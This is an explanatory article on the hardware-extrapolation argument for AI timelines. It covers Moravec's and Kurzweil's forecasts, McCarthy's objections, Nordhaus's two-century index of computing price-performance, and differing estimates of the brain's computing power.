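# Growth in computing power since the nineteenth century as an argument about AI timelines

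## What is the argument from cheaper computing to human-level AI?

The argument from cheaper computing uses the falling price of computation to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. Human-level AI here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A dollar buys over a trillion times more computation now than it did when clerks did sums by hand. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus, puts the gain in computer performance at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard of comparison. If prices keep falling at a similar pace, an ordinary computer will at some point perform as many operations per second as a human brain, so a shortage of hardware should not hold back AI for long.

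Hans Moravec, a roboticist, worked out the argument at Stanford University in 1976 and was still refining it at Carnegie Mellon University more than twenty years later. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, published his own version around 2000. Both extrapolated the past trend in computing prices and compared it with an estimate of how much computing the brain does to get a date for human-level AI.

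### The premises and the two conclusions

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Price-performance, the amount of computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys after adjustment for inflation, has grown roughly exponentially for over a century.
2. It will go on growing that way.
3. Researchers can estimate the computing power of the human brain.
4. The rising line of price-performance crosses the level of the brain at a date that anyone can calculate from the growth rate and the brain estimate.
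5. Once the lines cross, human-level AI follows soon.

This list could support a weak conclusion, that hardware is no longer the limit on AI after the crossing date, or a strong one, that human-level AI arrives near that date. Premises 1 to 4 support only the weak conclusion, because they describe machines and brains but not programs. Someone could accept all four and still expect to wait three hundred years for human-level AI, because nobody knows what program to run. The strong conclusion therefore also needs premise 5 to connect the hardware date to a date for AI.

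Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, condensed the argument, which they attributed to Moravec, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, as follows: hardware progress will deliver inexpensive processing power beyond that of the brain within several decades; if such power were inexpensive, people would probably develop the software within two more decades; so there will probably be human-level AI before 2060. If the software took two centuries instead, the hardware premise could still be true, but the argument would no longer support the 2060 forecast.

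The philosopher David Chalmers rejected this step in *The Singularity* (2010). He thought the biggest bottleneck was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and concluded that "hardware extrapolation is not a good guide here." He still gave human-level AI before 2100 a probability of over one-half, though he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

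Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book on robots, argued that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap hardware of sufficient power in the 2020s, but thought machines might take about half a century to overtake people at what he considered the hardest human skills, such as locomotion and social interaction. He based the link between hardware and intelligence on the history of AI, claiming that programs improve as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. He attributed the field's poor progress between 1960 and 1990 to a typical AI program having about the same computing power in 1990 as in 1960, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful.

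Kurzweil reached nearly the same conclusion with a more careful argument. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that brain-scale hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition," so he drew only the weak conclusion from the hardware curve alone. For the software, he argued separately that brain scanners also improve exponentially, so researchers will eventually see the brain in enough detail to copy its design. Adding this argument led him to the strong conclusion, and by 2005, as Chalmers notes, he was predicting human-level AI by 2030. His prediction therefore depends on two extrapolations, one about chips and one about neuroscience. Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists found the second overoptimistic.

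### Units, doublings and the crossing date

Moravec measured computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. He wrote that about 1 MIPS is enough to track a white line on a mottled background in live video, and about 100 MIPS is enough to follow a road. Most recent work uses FLOP/s instead. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part (2.5 times 0.3, say), and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. MIPS can't be converted to FLOP/s at a fixed rate, because many instructions involve no floating-point arithmetic.

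A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its speed of growth is usually stated as a doubling time, the time it takes to double. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings.

Here is how the date falls out, using Moravec's own round figures. In 1997 a personal computer delivered a little over 100 MIPS, and he put the brain at 100 million MIPS. The gap is a factor of a million, which is six orders of magnitude or twenty doublings (two multiplied by itself twenty times is 1,048,576). If computers double in power every year, the gap closes in twenty years. At eighteen months per doubling it takes thirty years, and at two years per doubling it takes forty. As a formula:

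waiting time = doubling time × log₂(brain estimate ÷ what the budget buys now)

Proponents worry little about the brain estimate, largely because of the logarithm in this formula. If the brain needs ten times more computation than Moravec thought, that adds 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years at the fastest of those rates and between six and seven at the slowest. Kurzweil also argued that errors of orders of magnitude move the prediction by relatively few years. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it changes the entire wait in proportion.

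The crossing date also depends on a guess about how much someone would pay for the machine. Moravec observed that the most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his figure for the brain. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when the world had plenty of inexpensive people. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Lowering the budget from $20 million to $1,000 is a factor of 20,000, or slightly more than fourteen doublings. The choice of budget can therefore shift the date further than a tenfold error in the figure for the brain.

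Nearly every chart in this literature has a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps up the page stand for equal multiplications, so steady exponential growth is a straight line. Moravec's (1998) chart *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* plots MIPS per $1,000 of computer since 1900, with each major division a factor of a thousand. Its line bends upward because the doubling time was shrinking. Moravec puts the doubling time at two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, eighteen months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s, which are the three rates in the example above. A forecaster has to choose which rate to project forward, and assuming a doubling time of two years instead of one doubles the predicted wait. Logarithmic charts also make large differences look small. On Moravec's chart, two machines that differ tenfold in MIPS per dollar are only a third of a division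 apart.

### Moore's law and the longer curve

Moore's law is a narrower claim about a shorter period than the whole trend, though people often use the name for both. Gordon Moore, of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which he put at about two years in 1975. Chips date from around 1958, so his observation cannot cover earlier machines. The whole trend starts with mechanical calculators and continues through machines built from electrical relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, then chips.

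The two also measure different things, since Moore counted components and the long curve tracks computation per dollar. Kurzweil thought speed per unit of cost was the better measure because it reflects design improvements that a transistor count misses. One example is pipelining, in which a processor starts the next instruction before finishing the last.

The argument about AI depends on the long curve of price-performance, not on Moore's law. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but thought price-performance would keep improving because of what he called the law of accelerating returns, the idea that each generation of tools speeds up the making of the next. If he was right, premise 2 would still hold after Moore's law ended. Conversely, Moore's law could continue without helping the argument if manufacturers kept packing more components onto a chip but the price of each component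 stopped falling.

### Raw power against missing ideas

Moravec came to this argument through robot vision. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) calculated that the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research in the early 1970s, needed 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as a filter that subtracts the local average, to a picture of a million points. He then estimated how much computing human vision does. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, the eye handles about ten images a second, and he assumed that the visual cortex was thick enough to perform a thousand simple operations on each image. That makes 10,000 picture-wide operations per second, 1.6 million times what a PDP-10 could do. He divided this factor by ten because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

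Moravec also reached this number using information theory. He treated each of the brain's 40 billion neurons as a switch that can change state once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second, against at most about 10 million for the PDP-10. Dividing the two gives four million, which he described as about a million. These estimates are rough. A PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so a million of them come to roughly a million MIPS, and by 1998 Moravec's figure for the brain was a hundred times larger.

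Moravec then estimated that the price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and tenfold over the five after that. In 1976 about $1,000 bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. He concluded that in ten years a million dollars should buy the equivalent of a million such machines, which would put human equivalence within reach. A later version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), predicts human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade."

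In the 1976 essay, Moravec also defended the step from power to intelligence by analogy with flight. Flying with a weak engine is very hard, but "with enough power anything will fly," even a roof shingle, and engineers can refine the wings once something is in the air. Similarly, AI researchers with fast machines could try out wasteful methods, compare them by experiment and improve the ones that worked. He accused his field's leaders of "scientific snobbery" for wanting to discover the laws of intelligence first, as if rocket builders had waited for universal laws of rocket construction. The essay still persuades some researchers. A computer-vision researcher quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026) describes going back to it after a simple system with vastly more training computation beat the researcher's own handcrafted designs in early 2021.

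The colleagues Moravec was attacking had held their view from the start. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues conceded in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) that current computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. Even so, they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but the inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

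John McCarthy, who was also at Stanford, answered Moravec within weeks in the short, blunt *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times the increase Moravec was asking for. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, "and perhaps human-level vision," if somebody programmed them well enough. He also called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known simply false.

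McCarthy's best objection is that a slow computer running the right program still gives the right answer, just later. By Moravec's estimates, a PDP-10 should fully process a picture of a million points in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and a newer model should do it in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he had a brute-force solution to vision, he could have run it and shown the result.

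The flight analogy suggests a partial answer. Fast machines matter for finding the program as well as for running it, because nobody can develop a method by trial and error when each trial takes two days. McCarthy partly agreed, allowing that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. But this claim is weaker than Moravec's original one, because it is only that computing power helps researchers find ideas, which leaves open how many ideas are missing.

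The disagreement between Moravec and McCarthy depends partly on which abilities each had in mind. Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) discusses the view that hardware is sufficient and only concepts are lacking. He found this view plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing," because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, more than any computer built by then could handle. McCarthy had applied his "perhaps" to vision.

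McCarthy (2007) kept his main position in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a revision of his introduction to AI for lay readers. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them." Moravec had found those same machines too slow by a factor of a million. McCarthy added that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come.

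## How can a clerk, a census tabulator and a modern chip be measured on one scale?

The argument's first premise is that price-performance has grown exponentially, and the evidence for it comes from comparing clerks and machines that did very different work. A clerk in 1850 added up ledgers with a pen, a tabulator in 1890 counted holes in cards, and a personal computer in 2006 could play chess and simulate a car crash. Nordhaus collected prices and performance figures for 253 devices and put them on one scale.

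Nordhaus counted how many times a second a device can do a standard bundle of work. As machines improved, he switched to harder bundles, then linked the results into a single series. An ideal index would follow everything people use computers for, from adding to DNA sequencing, and weight each use by its value. He couldn't build one because almost nobody recorded what people did with their machines or what each use was worth.

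### A clerk as the unit of computing

The unit of computer power is one person calculating with pencil and paper. Anyone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has a computer power of one, and a machine that does the work of ten such people has a computer power of ten.

To combine the two times into one number, Nordhaus used a formula of Moravec's, which treats computing as the production of information:

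computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The bottom half is the average time per operation, in seconds, if a machine does seven additions for every multiplication. The top half measures the information each operation handles. A word is the number a machine takes in at once, and both its length and the memory are in bits (binary digits). For the clerk, the bottom half is (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8, or about 16 seconds. A five-digit number needs about 16 bits, and Nordhaus gives the clerk 3.3 bits of memory, enough for one decimal digit. The top half is 6 + 1.7 + 8, also about 16, so the clerk scores one.

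*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), a draft of the same study, assumed a slower clerk, who took ten seconds for the addition and two minutes for the multiplication. By the formula above, the 2007 clerk is about one and a half times as fast, which by itself lowers every machine's score by about a third.

### Machines that could only add

Until the Second World War, nearly all commercial machines did nothing but add. Nordhaus could therefore compare them by how long they took to add numbers of the same length. When a machine couldn't multiply, he assumed that its operator would multiply by repeated addition.

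His best early evidence is a test that the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published in 1909, using a clerk paid eight dollars a week. The clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of ledger figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine, which is six times faster. This is about as fair as early comparisons get, since both trials used the same person and the same numbers. But Burroughs published the test in a book meant to persuade offices to buy its machine.

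A device's speed depends on who operates it. In Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan. The champion added fifty numbers of three to six digits in 75 seconds on average, and the calculator operator took 120. Nordhaus estimates that the champion was about 4.5 times as fast as a clerk with a pencil. But he estimates from the requirements of Japanese licensing exams in the 1950s that someone with the lowest grade of abacus licence was only about 10 percent faster than the clerk.

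### Hollerith's tabulator

The tabulator is harder to place, because it did a different job. For the 1880 US census, clerks made tally marks in small squares and then counted them. Herman Hollerith, who had worked on that census, wanted to record each person as a pattern of holes in a card. In April 1889 he explained in *An Electric Tabulating System* how a machine would read the cards. An operator lays a card on a plate and lowers a box of spring-loaded pins onto it. Where there is a hole, a pin passes through into a small cup of mercury and closes an electrical circuit, which advances a counter by one.

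When the government tried out the tabulator in 1889, it got through 10,491 cards in 5.5 hours, according to Nordhaus, which is 0.53 cards a second. It couldn't subtract, multiply or divide, and it could add only by counting up one at a time.

The number of clerks a tabulator was worth depends on the task. It was faster than anything else available for counting people by category, but very slow at adding large numbers. At 0.53 cards a second and one count per card, an operator would need about six and a half hours to add 12,345 to a total, which takes the standard clerk seven seconds. The answer also depends on what counts as one operation, since a single card could move several counters at once. Nordhaus's 2002 draft treated the whole card, with its 288 punching positions, as one 288-bit word. In the 2007 formula, a word that long would give the tabulator about ten times as much credit per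 operation as the clerk, although all the machine does with the card is add one to some counters.

The rate of 0.53 cards a second also leaves out the labour of punching the cards. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine* gives times for what appears to be the same trial, which it dates to 1888. Hollerith needed 72.5 hours to record the data on cards and 5.5 hours to tabulate them. His two rivals needed 100.5 and 144.5 hours to record the data, and 44.5 and 55.5 hours to tabulate it. The Franklin Institute's *Case Files* identify them as the statisticians Charles Pidgin and William Hunt, who copied the data onto coloured slips or cards.

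Hollerith was eight to ten times faster than his rivals at tabulation, but only about two to two and a half times faster over the whole job, which took him 78 hours and each of them between 145 and 200. He knew that punching the cards was the bottleneck, and wrote that the time needed for a census would depend on how fast a clerk could punch them and how many clerks were doing it.

Even the reading speed is uncertain. The Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census* puts an average operator in the 1890 census at about 7,000 cards a day, or about 15 a minute over an eight-hour day. The trial rate works out at 32 a minute, and the U.S. Census Bureau says an experienced clerk could manage 80.

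### Linking old tests to new ones

Addition time stops being a good guide once machines can store programs and do many kinds of work. For computers from the Second World War until about 1975, Nordhaus used a measure that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. According to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), Knight covered 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and 63 more from 1963 to 1967, and based their speeds on about 30 characteristics. He recorded cost as seconds of computer time per dollar of rent, because most users rented their machines.

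Knight's measure has two advantages over Moravec's. It includes the time a machine spends on input and output, and it uses a realistic mix of operations. Nordhaus notes that Knight derived this mix from 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs, such as accounting and inventory control, running on IBM machines. Moravec assumed a mix of seven additions to one multiplication.

For later machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers run and time. The newest he used, SPEC2000, includes chess, word processing, face recognition and a simulation of particle physics. A clerk could not attempt most of these tasks, so Nordhaus could not compare clerks with modern chips directly. He instead used machines that had scores on both an older and a newer test to convert scores on one into scores on the other.

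The main link between these measurements is the VAX 11-780, a computer made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. By convention it runs at 1 MIPS, and Nordhaus rates it as equivalent to about 150 million clerks. It also scores 1,657 on one version of Dhrystone, a benchmark from 1984. Clerks were never timed on Dhrystone, but the VAX allows an indirect comparison. A computer that scores 16,570, ten times as high as the VAX, is rated at 10 MIPS and is therefore equivalent to about 1.5 billion clerks.

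This conversion also puts the clerk at less than a hundred-millionth of a MIPS. Moravec's estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, is sixteen orders of magnitude higher. The figures differ because Nordhaus measures how fast people do sums on paper, while Moravec was estimating everything the brain does. The bottom of Nordhaus's scale therefore doesn't indicate how much computing power a brain has.

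Errors could build up at each link in the chain, so Nordhaus had a colleague test a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on arithmetic. It did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60. By Moravec's formula, applied directly to these times, the Dell equals 470 billion clerks. By the chained index, it equals 410 billion. A 15 percent gap is small across eleven orders of magnitude, so the linking seems to have introduced little error. But the test covers only addition and multiplication, so it doesn't show whether the index is accurate for other kinds of work.

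Nordhaus compared benchmarks for modern computers and found that they gave different rates of improvement. On one set of thirty personal computers from 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar improved by 46 percent a year on the SYSmark98 benchmark and by 27 percent on WorldBench. He asked the sources of the tests why the results differed but got no explanation. Between 1992 and 2002, WorldBench showed growth of 68 percent a year, against 86 percent for his own index. Over ten years that difference compounds to a factor of about 2.7.

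### From speed to price

To turn speed into price-performance, Nordhaus needed the cost of running each machine for a second. He charged each machine 10 percent of its price a year in interest and 10 percent in depreciation, assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, and added estimated operating costs. Before operating costs, a $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour. An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), assumed 30 percent depreciation, which would double this cost, a small difference on a scale of trillions.

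The cost of a clerk's computations is essentially wages. A million computations at one a second take 278 hours, which Nordhaus prices at $458 in 2006 dollars, or about $1.65 an hour. By 2006, a million computations cost around $0.00000000006.

At first, the cost of computation fell by less than speed rose. The typical device of the late nineteenth century was about six and a half times as fast as a clerk, but each computation still cost about a third as much, because someone had to buy the machine and pay its operator a higher wage than in 1850.

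Nordhaus reports the total gain from 1850 to 2006 by three standards. The doublings and doubling times below follow from his totals.

| Standard | Growth, 1850–2006 | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computations per second | 2.05 trillion times | 40.9 | 3.8 years |
| Computations per dollar, adjusted for general prices | 7.1 trillion times | 42.7 | 3.7 years |
| Computations per hour's wage | 73 trillion times | 46.1 | 3.4 years |

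The wage standard gives the largest gain because wages rose about tenfold relative to other prices between 1850 and 2006. That rise multiplies the gain from computation itself becoming trillions of times cheaper.

The 76 trillion in the paper's summary must be the gain relative to wages, though the table gives 73 trillion. The source of the summary's lower figure, 1.7 trillion, is less clear. It is closest to the gain in speed, which doesn't involve prices. The paper's conclusion gives the gain in constant dollars as about 2 trillion, but the table gives 7.1 trillion. The table is more likely to be right, since a fall from $458 to $0.00000000006 is a factor of between seven and eight trillion. Roughly 7 trillion is therefore the best figure for price-performance.

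These discrepancies matter little for the argument about AI. The summary's lowest and highest estimates of growth differ by a factor of 45, but they amount to about 41 and 46 doublings over 156 years, or an average doubling time of 3.8 or 3.4 years. The average is a poor basis for a forecast, because the trend broke around 1944 and growth was far faster afterward.

### Three curves that share their data

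Moravec and Kurzweil drew their own curves. Moravec's chart plots MIPS per $1,000 for 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. Kurzweil's plots calculations per second per $1,000 over the same century, and steve.blog's *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) called an updated version of it "the most important chart in technology business." All three authors found enormous growth since the 1940s, but their findings are not independent because they shared much of their data.

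Kurzweil lists sixteen sources for his chart *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*. Most are online chronologies, magazine articles and histories of computing, but two are Moravec's file of computer data and his book *Mind Children*. Moravec's file is also a source for a related chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*.

Nordhaus wrote in 2001 that his data, which then covered 107 devices, drew heavily on Moravec's and also used Kurzweil's. Where sources disagreed, he averaged them. If some of Kurzweil's figures also came from Moravec, averaging the two counted the same measurement twice.

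Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil had explained how he rated the machines built before 1945, and when Nordhaus asked them, he got no useful reply. With help from Eric Weese of Yale University, Nordhaus found at least partial performance data for ten of the eighteen earliest systems. He found nothing reliable on the other eight, which included the Monroe calculator and the first two computers built by the German engineer Konrad Zuse. A year later, Nordhaus reported that some of Moravec's data were inaccurate and that he was checking everything against original sources.

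By 2007 Nordhaus had replaced much of the inherited data. For computers from 1945 onwards, he relied mainly on US Army surveys, Knight's studies and a list kept by John McCallum. His final series is therefore a partial check on Moravec's, though it still uses Moravec's formula. Kurzweil's curve is a much weaker check, because an error in Moravec's file could have passed into it.

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review by a group that studies AI forecasting, found the same problem elsewhere. Koh and Magee had taken most of their data from Moravec, and Muehlhauser and Rieber then extended that series to 2014. The review suggested checking Moravec's data because people had reused them so widely.

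AI Impacts also found a series that seemed more independent of Moravec's data. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had worked from McCallum's list, which doesn't appear to draw directly on Moravec. They found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, a doubling time of 1.7 years. In the data of Muehlhauser and Rieber, and in Nordhaus's 2001 draft, tenfold growth took about five years from the 1940s onwards, a doubling time of about 1.5 years. The rates are similar, so the post-war trend doesn't depend on Moravec's file. For the years before 1940, AI Impacts had only series derived from Moravec's, and even these disagree about how fast computing improved.

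### What the scale leaves out

The early part of the curve is based on very few machines. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had made only about 1,500 calculating machines by 1890, compared with 910,000 by 1920. The first to sell in significant numbers was Thomas de Colmar's arithmometer. Nordhaus tried to use a version of it and gave up after an hour without completing an addition. He gathered data on 32 devices from before 1940 and considered the figures reasonably reliable for only 12.

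Estimates for a single early machine can differ by a factor of three, or about 1.6 doublings. This hardly affects a total of more than forty doublings, but it matters far more for the growth rate before the war, because Nordhaus puts the entire gain from skilled clerk to mechanical calculator at perhaps tenfold.

The change in tasks is a deeper problem, and Nordhaus argues that it makes his estimate too low, if anything. An index based only on addition would hardly differ from his, because from 1900 to 1978 his measure of computer power grew at almost the same rate as the speed of addition. If the index had used the tasks of 2006 throughout, the fall in cost would look even larger, since most of those tasks were impossible in 1900 at any price. In his 2002 draft, Nordhaus was less sure about the 1990s, when the benchmarks gave conflicting results.

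This is a good reply to someone who doubts that computing got much cheaper, but it is less useful for forecasting AI, because nobody knows what mix of operations an intelligent machine would have to perform. The choice of measure can shift a forecast by more than a decade. AI Impacts reports that Sandberg and Bostrom found tenfold growth every 5.6 years in MIPS per dollar but every 7.7 years in FLOP/s per dollar. At those rates, the millionfold gap that Moravec saw in 1997 between a personal computer and the brain would take 34 years to close on the first measure and 46 on the second.

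The cost figures are incomplete too. An adding machine needed little besides a roll of paper, while a modern computer needs software, storage and a network connection. Nordhaus leaves out both the cost of these extras and what they contribute. Knight's index allows for input and output time, but the series omits the cost of preparing the data and writing the programs. For Hollerith's tabulator, preparing the data took thirteen times as long as tabulating them.

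The price of a computer also covers parts that do no computing. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218. Nordhaus calculated that if computation made up the whole price of a computer in 1965 and a quarter of it in 2005, leaving out the other parts would change the annual fall in the price of computation over those forty years from 45 to 48 percent.

Official price statistics differ much more from Nordhaus's index. Between 1969 and 2004, the US government's price index for computers fell by 23 percent a year relative to prices in general, while Nordhaus found that the price of computer power fell by about 51 percent a year over almost the same period. Both are logarithmic rates, which compound continuously. Over 35 years, computers become about 3,000 times cheaper at the official rate, and computation becomes about 50 million times cheaper at Nordhaus's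 rate.

Nordhaus gives two reasons for the gap between his price index and the official ones. Government statisticians price a computer's components and features, whereas he prices the work it does. Computers also have parts that do things other than compute, and those parts have not become cheaper as fast. The argument about AI needs an index like Nordhaus's because it compares a computer's operations per second with a brain's. But a 50-million-fold fall in the price of an operation doesn't mean that computers became 50 million times more useful for the money.

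## How much computing would match a human brain?

The argument's third premise is that researchers can estimate the computing power of the brain. Nobody can run a benchmark on a brain, so every estimate is indirect. Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to do the job of one piece of nervous tissue, a job engineers could already program, and scaled that up to the whole brain. Kurzweil multiplied the number of connections in the brain by how often he thought each one works. Their figures differ by a factor of 200. Later estimates are much further apart, mainly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's biology a machine would have to copy.

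The estimates also use different units: instructions, "calculations" and FLOPs. This matters less here than for the price data, because hardly anyone claims to know the brain's computing power to within a factor of ten.

### Scaling up from the retina

In 1998 Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot-vision programs do similar work. The retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its output to the brain along a million nerve fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second.

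From his own work on robots, Moravec knew that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The rest is multiplication:

- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the brain's volume divided by the retina's) = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second

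The first two steps are reasonable if detecting edges and movement is all the retina does. The third step is much weaker, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec could instead have scaled by the number of neurons, which he puts at 100 billion for the brain, a thousand times as many as in the retina. That would give 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his figure. Scaling by volume implies that a neuron in the retina performs ten instructions a second, while the average neuron in the brain performs 1,000. That could be right if neurons elsewhere in the brain have more connections and do more work, but evidence from the retina can't show whether they do.

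The estimate also depends on how much of the retina is included. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec redid the calculation by weight. He described the retina as two centimetres across and half a millimetre thick, but counted only the tenth of a millimetre that holds the image-processing circuits. This layer weighs 0.02 grams, and the brain is 75,000 times heavier, so he again got about 100 million MIPS. If he had included the light-sensing cells that make up most of the thickness, the brain would have been only about 15,000 times heavier and his estimate about five times lower.

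Moravec thought that chess supported his figure. In 1997 the chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its special-purpose chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS would, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched.

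This is a very weak check, because nobody measured Kasparov's efficiency. One thirtieth is the number that makes the two sides agree. If Moravec had put the brain at a billion MIPS, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have worked just as well. Efficiency also varies enormously between tasks. Moravec estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one part in 100 trillion of what he thought the brain could do. With so much room to adjust the efficiency, almost any brain estimate is compatible with the result of a chess match. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec 1998) reached the same 100 million MIPS without mentioning Deep Blue.

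Moravec also checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS against the brain's memory. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which fits his estimate. But one byte per synapse is a guess. Moravec attributed the ratio in computers to people wanting machines to respond at human speed, and he noted that machines built for other purposes depart from it.

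### Counting connections

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a figure he described as conservatively high. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He had already used the figure in 1999, according to Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

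The 200 is the doubtful number in Kurzweil's multiplication. A synapse signals mostly when a brief electrical pulse, or spike, arrives from another neuron. Carlsmith puts the average rate at 0.1 to 1 spike a second, mostly because spikes take so much energy. One study he relies on, by Peter Lennie, estimates 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

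At Carlsmith's firing rates, Kurzweil's 100 trillion connections handle only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes a second. If each spike counts as one calculation, the result is no higher than Moravec's figure. An inflated firing rate could therefore explain the entire gap between Kurzweil's and Moravec's estimates, although Kurzweil was counting each connection's capacity rather than its average activity.

Many other people have done the same multiplication. Carlsmith lists versions published between 1989 and 2017, with results from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The results differ mainly because of the assumed numbers of synapses and spikes. A flaw in the shared method would affect them all, so they are poor evidence for one another.

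Kurzweil's later figures vary more than his early ones. Carlsmith reports several from Kurzweil's 2005 book:

- 10¹⁴ calculations a second, scaled up from a program that imitates the brain's way of locating sounds;
- 10¹⁵, scaled up from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, which took about 10,000 calculations a second per neuron;
- 10¹⁹ as an upper limit for simulating an individual's personality, which allows 1,000 calculations for every signal that crosses a connection.

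In 2012 Kurzweil returned to 10¹⁴, this time by estimating the computation needed to imitate small "pattern recognizers" in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. His estimates therefore span five orders of magnitude, and the highest is for the most faithful copy of the brain.

### Imitating the brain or simulating it

A computer could imitate what the brain does, or it could simulate how the brain does it. Similarly, a pocket calculator can do everything a mechanical adding machine does without modelling its gears. A program that did model the gears would need far more computing to arrive at the same sum.

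Moravec estimated the computing power that very efficient programs would need to imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. He conceded that his figure of 1,000 instructions a second per neuron was probably too low to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses a second.

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power whole brain emulation would need. Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of the brain's parts that is accurate enough to behave like the original. The amount of computing power depends on how small those parts are. The figures below are Sandberg and Bostrom's, as Carlsmith and AI Impacts report them.

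| Level of detail | What the model follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neural network | Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ |
| Protein complexes | The states of groups of proteins | 10²⁷ |
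| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ |

The top and bottom rows differ by 28 orders of magnitude. The computing needed to simulate a brain therefore depends on the level of detail chosen, though nobody proposes the last row as a practical plan. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, the consensus seemed to fall between the spiking network and the metabolome, which still differ by a factor of ten million. Carlsmith warns that the attendees were far from a random sample. He also thinks the figures are very rough. The inputs for the spiking network are 10¹⁵ connections, ten FLOPs for each and 1,000 time steps a second, which should give 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸.

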